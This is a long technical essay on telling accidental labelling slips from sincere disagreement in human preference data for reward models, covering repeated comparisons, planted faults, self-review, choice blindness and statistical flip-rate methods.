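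In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed, along with check items in which the two responses were identical. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while ratings from different people were within one point of each other in 78–84% of cases, depending on the kind of similarity. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference, but the study shows that researchers can combine repeats and checks in one task.

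### A combined design

A developer could adapt that design to preference labels. In a session of 100 comparisons, 80 might be new pairs, 10 might be repeats from two weeks earlier, 8 might contain a planted fault, and 2 might show identical replies. The repeats would have the replies swapped and the earlier choices hidden, because showing raters their earlier labels would test whether they defend them. At least one other rater would see each repeated pair.

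Every comparison would offer separate options for "equally good", "equally bad", "cannot compare" and "cannot tell". The developer could measure τ without forcing a choice by scoring all four options as 0 and calculating the covariance between a rater's first and second scores. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeating the no-preference option also reveals whether some raters choose it habitually, and whether those raters lean towards one response. This would help the developer distinguish close pairs from raters with a high threshold for naming a winner.

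With 100 raters, one session each would provide 1,000 repeats and 800 planted faults. If the flip rate were 5%, the faults would measure it to within about 1.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough for the group, but eight faults are too few to measure an individual's rate, since a rater who slips 5% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all eight right. Spreading the faults across the session would show whether slips increase as raters tire. The identical replies would show whether raters use the tie options and which side they favour when they don't.

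The measured flip rate would then allow a correction to the repeats. If D is the observed rate of self-contradiction in forced choices and D₀ is the rate without slips,

1 − 2D = (1 − 2ε)²(1 − 2D₀).

In the invented example, D was 30%. With a flip rate of 5%, D₀ would be about 25%, so most of the contradictions would remain even if nobody slipped. This correction assumes that raters slip as often on ordinary pairs as on planted faults. If planted faults are easier to notice than the differences in ordinary pairs, the flip rate on ordinary pairs is higher and D₀ is lower.

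## Whether raters stand by their labels on review

Repeating a single comparison cannot distinguish a slip from wavering, because the rater's answers differ in both cases. Another way to look for slips is to show raters their labels and ask whether they stand by them, counting a label as an error if the rater withdraws it. A rater who meant to choose the warm reply to the nervous presenter but clicked on the blunt one should withdraw the label, while a rater who sincerely preferred the blunt reply should defend it, even if everyone else prefers the warm one.

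### Labels that annotators withdraw

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turned this definition into a procedure, using natural language inference rather than preference data. For each item, annotators read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The 500 items came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed about every item.

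The four annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics. In the first round, they gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all four annotators' labels and reasons, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejects their own reason for it.

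In one item, the first statement is that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. The second is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator labelled this an entailment because "the speaker does not understand". The label looks like a slip, because that reason seems to belong to a different item and all four annotators, including the one who chose the label, later rejected it.

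Another withdrawn label is harder to classify. In the first sentence, a newspaper might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second it costs as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction, then withdrew the label, although two of the other three accepted the reason given for it. In the second round, this annotator had read a colleague's point that the text gives only the lowest price, so they may simply have changed their mind.

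| Labels counted | Labels with reasons | Distinct labels, all items | Distinct labels per item | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels their authors stood by | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that at least two of three peers accepted | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's α, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Annotators stood by 88.6% of their labels, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing the errors eliminated only about a third of the labels beyond one per item. These rates would probably differ in ordinary data, because the researchers chose items that people had already disagreed on.

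Annotators withdrew 16% of their entailment labels and 18% of their contradiction labels, but only 6% of their neutral ones. They also stood by 92 neutral labels that their peers rejected. Neutral labels are apparently easier to defend because they make a weaker claim.

### A shared truth and a rater's own truth

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyses these labels using two standards of error. Under the first, a label is wrong if it differs from the consensus, defined as the label whose reasons received the most approvals. Under the second, a label is wrong if the rater who gave it later rejects the reason for it. Errors under the first standard resemble contrary labels, while those under the second are closer to slips.

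The two standards give opposite results on ambiguous items, where annotators accepted reasons for more than one label. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error against the consensus by about nine, but multiplied the odds that an annotator would withdraw their own label by 0.68. For a typical annotator, the fitted models imply that ambiguity raises consensus errors from about 6% to 35% and lowers withdrawals from about 8% to 6%. Annotators often disagreed with the consensus on these items but still stood by their own labels.

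The definition of ambiguity produces part of this result. If one annotator gives an unusual label, later withdraws it, and nobody else accepts it, the item counts as unambiguous. Withdrawn labels therefore tend to fall in the unambiguous group, while every ambiguous item has an accepted label that differs from the consensus. The contrast still helps show how much the standard matters, but the sizes of the two effects are unreliable.

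Annotators also differed in how often they withdrew labels. In the fitted model, the typical annotator withdraws about 7%, while annotators one standard deviation above and below withdraw about 21% and 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. The differences seem to come from how strictly people review rather than how carefully they label. Across all the second-round judgements, judges one standard deviation stricter than average approved about 76% of reasons, and those one standard deviation more lenient approved about 97%. Approval depended much less on who had written the label, ranging only from 89% to 92% for annotators one standard deviation either side of average. A rater who withdraws many labels may therefore be a careful labeller who reviews strictly.

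Some of the variation that remains after review is stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of the four annotators wrote a label and its reason. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The classifier could use annotators' habits of wording as well as judgement, so this is only partial evidence of lasting disagreement.

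### Adapting the procedure to preferences

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expected the procedure to work for other tasks but had not tried it, and no published study seems to have applied it to preference pairs. The closest is the three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants could add notes explaining their choices, but the second session hid their earlier choices and asked for new ones, so nobody reviewed a label.

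For preference comparisons, the developer would need to ask raters on review whether they would still make the same choice, instead of whether a reason makes sense. In sentence inference, accepting a reason comes close to accepting the label, but a rater can find a reason for a preference sensible without sharing the preference. For example, a rater who would choose the warm reply can still accept "The blunt reply is quicker to act on" as a sensible reason for preferring the blunt one.

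Developers must also be able to return each label to the person who gave it. Jha notes that HelpSteer2 contains no annotator identities, and that few preference datasets with several labels per pair keep each annotator's labels separate. Outside researchers therefore could not carry out a self-review on many existing datasets.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Self-review assumes that raters will notice when a label does not match their judgement. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. After ten of the comparisons, a new page asked them to explain their choice. Six of these pages showed the response they had chosen. On the other four, Wu secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said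 they had selected it.

Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 14%. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

| What the participant's reason described | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
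| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because it was too general | 71 | 35.5% |

In one comparison, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate", citing its claim about brightness.

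A swap resembles a wrong click because in both cases the interface attributes to raters a choice they did not intend. If people respond to both in the same way, asking for a reason immediately would expose about 9% of wrong clicks outright. Comparing reasons with labels could expose another 34.5%, where the rater describes the response they meant to choose. Neither method would expose the remaining 56.5%.

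A better review page would probably catch more swaps, since Wu's showed only one response and gave participants nothing to compare it with. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting, since nine who never reported one during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Both the 9% figure and the sorting of the reasons come from coding by language models. The 9% is more certain, because the models only had to check whether a reason mentioned the swap, whereas tracing a reason to one response or the other takes more judgement.

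The pairs were probably close as well. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. If nobody makes labeling errors, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that level of agreement at a margin of about 0.7. The experiment did not measure how strongly people preferred their choice, so it cannot show whether they would have caught more swaps on clear pairs. Wu found that language models used as judges accepted false attributions more readily when their preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak when the model had disagreed with the dataset's label.

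Telling raters that a label is theirs may encourage them to defend it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this pressure by removing names and waiting at least a month. Even when raters aren't told this, they may look for confirmation of their choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read during preference labelling, reports that raters reread part of the material in 54% of comparisons and returned to the chosen response more than to the rejected one. They may have been checking that their choice was good, or they may have chosen the response that already held their attention.

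A developer could measure how readily raters defend any label by reversing a few labels before the review. If raters approve of the reversed labels almost as often as the genuine ones, their approval is weak evidence that a label is right.

### No separate group of bad raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found no small group of unreliable people who caused most of the inconsistency. If there had been one, a developer could have removed those people and trusted the remaining labels. The study used ratings on 100-point scales, not choices between two responses. Its two datasets were PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

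The researchers counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on near-identical requests. By this measure, 36% of the paired ratings in PluriHarms were inconsistent. But four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of the children at risk. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

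PRISM reports 44 cases in which a person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. It attributes 25 of the 44 to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming a judgement on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. These explanations are interpretations, since a rating does not show why someone gave it.

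To compare annotators, the researchers divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings chosen at random. Most annotators averaged below 1, and their averages were spread continuously, with no separate cluster of inconsistent people. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the differences between annotators. In the fitted model, these differences accounted for only about 11% of the unexplained variation in the ratio, while differences between themes accounted for about half.

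This measure also penalises some careful raters. A rater who recognises that some privacy requests are harmless and others dangerous will give varied ratings within that theme. Ratings can also change without reversing a preference. A rater who scores two replies 60 and 64 one day and 75 and 80 the next has moved both by at least 15 points but still prefers the same one.

The results are nevertheless a reason not to simply screen out inconsistent annotators. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. A developer who removed them would adopt a stricter standard of harm, and might believe they had only reduced noise.

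Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest treating any changed answer to a repeated forced choice as inconsistent. That rule would penalise careful raters who happened to receive close pairs. The researchers accept that someone who chooses one response 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning from.

### Why close calls survive a review

On a near-equal pair, a rater can honestly defend either label. Suppose raters judge each pair afresh on review, with the same logistic error as before, and withdraw a label only if the other response now seems better by more than 2 units of margin. The table shows what they would withdraw if 5% of the original labels were flipped.

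| Margin Δ | Withdrawn, of labels for the better response | Withdrawn, of labels for the worse response | Share of withdrawn labels that are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 88% | 71% |

At a margin of zero, raters withdraw slips and sincere labels at the same rate. Slips make up 5% of withdrawn labels, the same as their share of all labels, so the review doesn't help distinguish slips from sincere labels. At a margin of 4, raters withdraw most of the labels that favor the worse response, and most withdrawn labels are slips. The threshold of 2 is an assumption, but any threshold gives the same result at a margin of zero.

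Written reasons can help identify label errors even on close pairs. If a rater writes "it is kinder" but the label favours the blunt reply, the mismatch suggests a wrong click. This works only when the reason is specific enough to show which response the rater meant, and more than a third of the reasons in Wu's swapped comparisons were not.

Sending back only the contrary labels for review can inflate the estimated margin. Suppose no rater slips, the true margin is 1, and the developer reverses the contrary labels that raters withdraw on review. The share of contrary labels falls from 27% to 20%, and a Bradley–Terry model fits a margin of 1.41. Reviewing every label lowers the fitted margin to 1.20, which is still too high because a second look acts partly like a second vote. Reviewed answers are also unsuitable for the covariance method of estimating standing disagreement, because raters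 who can see their first answer do not give an independent second one.

### Asking an expert instead

Raters cannot correct a label on review if they do not recognise the error. A rater without medical training who chose a reply recommending a dangerous dose could stand by that choice a month later, whereas a pharmacist would see the problem at once. Expert review is most useful for pairs like this, where one response contains a checkable mistake.

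Weber-Genzel and colleagues provide some evidence that a few trained judges are better than a large crowd at spotting label errors. They ranked the 878 distinct labels from most to least suspect and checked how near the top the withdrawn ones appeared. Average precision, which is higher when the errors come first, was 14.7 for a random order, 32.5 when they ranked labels by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen each one, and 46.5 when they ranked them by the number of approvals from the other trained annotators.

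The comparison favours the trained annotators, who had read the reasons, whereas the crowdworkers had only chosen labels. Total approvals also have a built-in advantage, because a label that several people gave collects more approvals and counts as an error only if all of them withdraw it. Average approvals per reason avoid this problem and still scored 42.2. But even among the 100 labels with the fewest total approvals, only 47 were errors. For the other 53, at least one annotator who had given the label stood by it, although their peers had largely rejected it.

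Experts also disagree with one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts' rankings from pairwise aesthetic judgements correlated with the group's ranking at between 0.78 and 0.92, so the experts shared a broad standard but did not apply it identically. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies differed because of their clinical outlooks. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers often label the same pairs differently. VariErr's trained annotators varied so much in strictness that whether a label passed could depend on who reviewed it.

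An expert who finds a factual error can justify correcting the label. If the expert just prefers the other reply, the developer should record that preference alongside the original label as another judgement on a close pair. Suppose the original rater chose the blunt reply and two of three experts choose the warm one. The four labels are then split two to two. Replacing the original label with the experts' majority choice would leave a single label for the warm reply and no record of the disagreement.

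## Scoring a single label as a likely error

A developer can ask raters to repeat or review a comparison only while they are still available. Most preference datasets contain one label per pair and no way to reach the rater, so the developer has to find slips by comparing each label with a model's prediction.

### How likely a contrary label is to be a slip

Suppose the developer knows the margin Δ and the flip rate ε, and finds a contrary label. The rater may have judged the better response to be better and then slipped, which has probability εp, where p = σ(Δ). Or the rater may have sincerely judged the worse response to be better, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). The probability that the label is a slip is therefore

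εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

Because p/(1 − p) equals exp(Δ), the odds of a slip are exp(Δ) × ε/(1 − ε). With a flip rate ε of 0.05, the odds are 1 to 19 at a margin Δ of zero and grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each unit of margin.

| Margin Δ | Chance of a slip, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 | 3% | 13% | 23% |
| 2 | 7% | 28% | 45% |
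| 4 | 36% | 74% | 86% |

With a flip rate of 0.05, a randomly picked label has a 5% chance of being a slip. A contrary label at a margin of 0.5 has an 8% chance, so on a near-equal pair it is hardly more suspect than any other label. A contrary label is more likely than not to be a slip only when the margin exceeds 2.94.

The chance that a label is an error also depends on the assumed flip rate. At a margin of 2, it ranges from 7% to 45% across the flip rates in the table. A developer who mistook a 25% rate of contrary labels for the flip rate would calculate a 71% chance at the same margin.

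*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately a single label can be identified as flipped. If flipped and faithful labels are equally common and the margin Δ is known, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 4. Finding every flip among n labels requires margins of about ln n, or about 12 for the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. At that margin, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about one contrary label in the whole dataset.

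### Loss and estimated margin

A common score for a suspect label is its training loss, the penalty −log σ(Δ) from reward-model training. The loss is 0.69 when the model predicts equal rewards and 4.02 when it predicts a margin of 4 against the label. Ranking labels by loss gives the same order as ranking them by estimated margin, if both come from the same model. The labels with the highest loss contradict the largest margins and are the most likely to be slips. It is difficult to choose how high the loss must be to flag a label as a likely error.

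*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes a rule that treats a fixed share of labels as incorrect. The rule picks the labels with the smallest reward gap (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's) and removes or reverses them. The researchers tried shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs at each of the margins 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with a flip rate of 0.05, and a reward model predicts every margin exactly. The dataset then contains about 200 slips and 905 contrary labels. The table shows what the rule would catch.

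| Share treated as incorrect | Slips among them | Share of all slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 115 of 400 (29%) | 58% |
| 20% | 152 of 800 (19%) | 76% |
| 30% | 170 of 1,200 (14%) | 85% |
| 40% | 181 of 1,600 (11%) | 91% |

At 30%, the rule selects every label that contradicts the reward ordering and some that match it. Reversing the selected labels would correct 170 slips and overwrite 1,030 sincere judgements. The resulting model might still rank responses better, so the share that performs best doesn't measure how many labels were slips.

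The benchmark also tests GPT-4o as a judge. A label counts as incorrect whenever GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher, however small the difference. In the example, even a judge that ordered every pair correctly would mark all 905 contrary labels as incorrect, though only 161 (18%) are slips.

Average loss is even more misleading. A rater who labels only equal pairs and never slips has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.28 for a rater who slips 5% of the time on pairs with a margin of 4. A developer who removed the raters with the highest average loss would remove the rater who never slips.

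### Ensembles and change over training

Some developers use several reward models instead of one. *Clean First, Align Later* describes a committee of publicly available reward models that votes on whether a label is incorrect. A vote records which response each model scores higher, but not by how much. If every model predicts a margin of 0.3 against the label, the vote is unanimous, yet with a flip rate of 0.05 the label has only a 7% chance of being a slip. Averaging the predicted margins would take their size into account.

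High disagreement within the ensemble can show where more labels would be useful, but not that the existing label is wrong. Models may disagree because the two responses are close, or because the pair is unlike anything in their training data. Neither reason depends on which response the rater chose, so reversing the label would not change the disagreement, as long as the models had not trained on that label. A label is more suspect when all the models predict a large margin against it, although they may share a bias, such as favouring longer replies.

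Other methods track the loss during training. Xu and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to fit clean data first and noisy labels later, so some methods keep only labels with a low loss. They also warn that these methods can discard correct labels. Sincere contrary labels and slips are both hard to learn because they go against the general pattern, so the model has to memorise them.

How a label's loss changes during training should be more informative than how late the model learns the label. In DPO, every predicted margin starts at zero, so every loss starts at 0.69. On a near-equal pair, the loss should stay close to that value until the model memorises the label. On a slip at a margin of 4, the loss should climb towards 4 as the model learns which response is better, then fall only if the model memorises the slip.

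### Flagged labels checked by hand

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a rare manual check of labels flagged by influence functions, which estimate how much each training label changes a model's performance on a chosen set of examples. In a test aimed at sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, annotators relabelled 100 flagged pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 100 random ones. They saw the responses in shuffled order without the original labels, and could declare a tie. They contradicted the original label on 55 of the flagged pairs and 33 of the random ones.

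The difference of 22 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 35) shows that the score does better than chance. But the paper calls a label "mislabeled" when the new annotators, who included its authors, preferred the other response. Two raters who never slip would disagree 33% of the time at a margin of about 1.3, so the random pairs may contain few slips. The researchers found a significant difference in quality between the responses in flagged pairs, which makes slips more plausible there, but some of the original raters may have sincerely preferred the sycophantic reply.

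*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a method for auditing training data, uses a language model to compare similar records and decide whether their labels contradict each other. The prompt tells the model to count a contradiction as real only if one of the chosen responses is fundamentally inferior, and to exclude any choice that is a "toss-up". This is a sensible way to separate errors from close calls, but it depends on the model recognising a toss-up, and the judge in *Diverging Preferences* usually picked a winner even when raters were divided.

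### A separate flip rate for every pair

Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO, has the right structure for separating slips from close calls because it models a flip as happening after the Bradley–Terry judgement. Each pair's flip rate is a logistic function of six features: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the language model, and their rewards. The absolute difference in reward is the size of the estimated margin.

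The method can separate label errors from close calls when something changes the flip rate but not the margin. Suppose raters skim long responses and make more mistakes on them, but length doesn't affect how clear the choice is. Long pairs will then have more contrary labels than short pairs with the same margin, even when one response is much better. The method can account for this difference by letting the flip rate depend on length.

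It cannot separate them when the flip rate is free to follow the margin. Suppose nobody slips, and a fitted model doubles every margin and assumes a flip rate of

ε = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)),

where Δ is the true margin. This model predicts exactly the same labels as the true one. At a margin of 1, for example, the doubled margin gives the better response an 88.1% chance and the assumed flip rate is 19.7%. The predicted share of labels for the better response is 0.803 × 0.881 + 0.197 × 0.119 = 0.731, which is σ(1). The assumed flip rate falls from 25% on equal pairs to about 10% at a margin of 2 and 2% at a margin of 4, so it is really describing choice variability.

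In the extreme case, the fitted margins are so large that the better response wins every judgement, and a flip rate of σ(−Δ) accounts for all the contrary labels. That rate is logistic in the margin, the same form Xu and colleagues use. No number of single labels can rule these models out. Limits on how far training moves the rewards may favour one of them, but not because it describes slips more accurately.

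Other features can cause the same confusion if they are related to closeness. Raters may disagree more often about two long replies because they skim, or because long replies are hard to compare. A developer would need long pairs with an obvious winner to tell these causes apart.

Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip rate converges, but they assume that the model already predicts the right choice probabilities and that none of those probabilities is close to one half. The method can also assign a near-equal pair a flip rate of 0.5, which gives the pair's label zero weight in training, so the label no longer helps keep the two rewards close.

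Their experiments with injected flips exclude many of the close calls, because they first removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less. This left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. They used a randomly initialised logistic model to select which labels to reverse, and the flip model they fitted used only the response lengths. With 40% of labels reversed, a one-billion-parameter model trained with their method identified the preferred response in 70.8% of test pairs, against 51.9% for plain DPO. The fitted flip rates clearly separated reversed labels from the rest.

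The experiment on the original labels kept the close pairs and used all six features. Accuracy rose from 68.2% with plain DPO to 73.1%, but the win rate hardly changed, at 66.9% against 67.0%. Since the true number of slips is unknown, these results don't show whether the fitted flip rates reflect slips or close calls.

### Tests with known flips

Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1 the label counts in full, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. The weight stays at 1 unless the model's predicted margin against the label exceeds a cut-off, which they set relative to the spread of margins in the dataset. Labels that the model contradicts only mildly therefore keep their full weight, in line with the slip formula.

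One simulation drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula and then reversed 5% or 10% of them, only in pairs whose margin was above a threshold.

| Flips occur only at margins of at least | Flips caught | Unflipped labels flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 87% | 1.1% | 87% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| 4.5 | 98% | 0.5% | 94% |

Given the spread of margins the researchers used, about 13% of the unflipped labels would be contrary, so the method left nearly all the sincere contrary labels alone. At the 3.5 threshold, PLC-DPO caught 99% of flips but also flagged 15% of the unflipped labels, and only 35% of its flags were right. The conditions were favourable because the reward followed a simple formula, the researchers tuned each method on comparisons with clean labels, and no close pair was flipped. Luo and colleagues point out that a flipped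 close call looks just like ordinary Bradley–Terry variation.

The flags were much less reliable with a real language model. The researchers reversed 10–30% of 19,852 UltraFeedback labels at random and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method flagged 30–31% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others. After one pass through the data, 17–42% of the flagged labels were reversed ones, compared with 24–50% after two passes, so the model needed some training before its margins were useful.

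Even so, the trained model's responses beat those of a model trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels 53–55% of the time, so a good win rate is weak evidence that a method has found the label errors. The amount of correction is also a poor guide to the flip rate. The method reduced the weights by about 3% on average both when 10% of labels were flipped and when none were.

Wu tested whether reversing labels does more damage on clear pairs or close ones. Wu reversed either the 30% of labels with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, then trained reward models on the result. Reversing the low-margin labels nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the high-margin ones left it largely intact. The smaller of two models ranked 40% of test pairs differently from an uncorrupted model after the low-margin reversal, and 23% after the high-margin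 reversal.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. Reversing every label moves the better response's share from 62% to 38% at a margin of 0.5, but from 98% to 2% at a margin of 4, so reversal should do more harm at the larger margin. If the low-margin labels had been coin tosses, reversing them would have changed nothing on average. They must have contained information useful for training the reward model, so a low estimated margin doesn't prove that raters found the choice close. Wu does not explain how the margins were calculated, so the result is hard to interpret further.

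Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, tested whether a model could recover the flip rate itself. Experts in the study compared the electronic structures of two crystals and chose the one with the flatter energy band. For the test, the researchers replaced the experts' choices on 2,714 comparisons with choices based on a computed flatness score, then reversed a known share at random.

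| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate | Most suspect labels that were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | none to find |
| 5% | 3.5% | about 33% |
| 10% | 9.5% | about 34% |
| 20% | 27.8% | about 38% |

The 95% intervals contained the true rate in all three tests with reversed labels, but finding the individual labels was harder. Among the highest-ranked labels, taking as many as the estimated flip rate implied, only about a third had been reversed (last column). That is much better than chance at a flip rate of 5%, but a developer who reversed them all would create more errors than they fixed. These labels also had no choice variability, because the computed score always favours the flatter band. The test therefore shows that the method can measure random flips, but not that it can separate them from close calls.

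### What simulated flips leave out

Real labeling errors may follow patterns, unlike random flips. If many raters misread the same kind of prompt in the same way, the reward model will learn their mistake as a preference, so the wrong labels will match its predictions and look correct.

The original labels in these experiments also contain errors. Wu estimates that Anthropic's dataset already contains 10–15% noise, based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, though close calls would also lower that agreement. When a method flags a label that nobody reversed on purpose, the label may be an error or a close call, and the experiment cannot show which.

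Flips may also be rarer in practice, which would make a smaller share of a method's flags correct. If a method flags 30% of flipped labels and 12% of other labels, about 52% of its flags are correct when 30% of labels are flipped. With the same rates, only about 12% of its flags are correct when 5% of labels are flipped.

### When the margin comes from the suspect labels

All these scores depend on a margin, which developers often estimate from the same labels they want to check. A reward model that has memorised a mistaken label will predict a margin that agrees with it. On part of their expert data, Okabe and colleagues estimated a flip rate of 6.8% when they scored the labels used for fitting and 30.4% when they scored held-out labels.

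To avoid this problem, they divided the comparisons into five groups and scored each group using a reward fitted to the other four. They kept all labels on the same pair in the same group, so that the model scoring a pair could not have learned from another rater's label on it.

Held-out fitting prevents memorisation but does not guarantee accurate margins. The 30.4% estimate used a rough approximation of the margin. In the test where no labels were reversed, that approximation gave an estimated flip rate of 21% and assigned 193 correct labels a slip probability above 95%. With a more accurate margin, the estimated flip rate was 1.6% and no label had a slip probability above 50%.

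Slips in the training data also shrink the fitted margins. A flip rate ε of 0.05 shrinks a margin of 4 to 2.65, which lowers the estimated chance that a contrary label is a slip from 74% to 43%. Given enough labels, the estimate cannot exceed 50%, because the fitted odds for the better response are at most (1 − ε)/ε and the slip formula multiplies them by ε/(1 − ε). Developers who want to score individual labels therefore need to include the flip rate when they fit the margins.

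*RLTHF* (2025), which directs human effort to the pairs that most need it, illustrates the circularity of checking labels with a model trained on them. The paper trained a reward model on all the human labels, reversed the labels that the model contradicted, and used the result as ground truth. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 20% of those on Reddit summaries. The paper acknowledges that errors are intertwined with hard-to-label pairs. Even raters who never slip would give contrary labels 25% of the time at a margin of 1.1, so many of the reversed labels may have reflected sincere preferences.

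The researchers found that language models improved more when trained on the reversed labels than on the originals, and concluded that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. But removing contrary labels can make the order of responses easier to learn even if those labels were correct, so the improvement doesn't show that they were errors. Using the altered labels as ground truth also favors any method that agrees with the first reward model.

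Outside evidence can avoid the circularity. Pairs with planted faults can supply the flip rate, and a separate group of raters can supply the margins. A score from another source works only if it measures what the raters had to judge. In Okabe and colleagues' study, 21% of the experts' votes contradicted the computed flatness score, but the estimated flip rate was only 5% (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%).

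Ten experts also judged the same 200 comparisons. On six of them, at least eight experts named a winner, and at least 80% of those experts chose against the score. The researchers would have expected about 0.5 such comparisons if the experts had shared no criterion of their own and had differed from the score only because some pairs were hard. The experts seem to have valued bands that were flat over only part of their range, a feature the score ignored. A developer who used the score to look for accidental errors would have flagged mostly sincere judgements.
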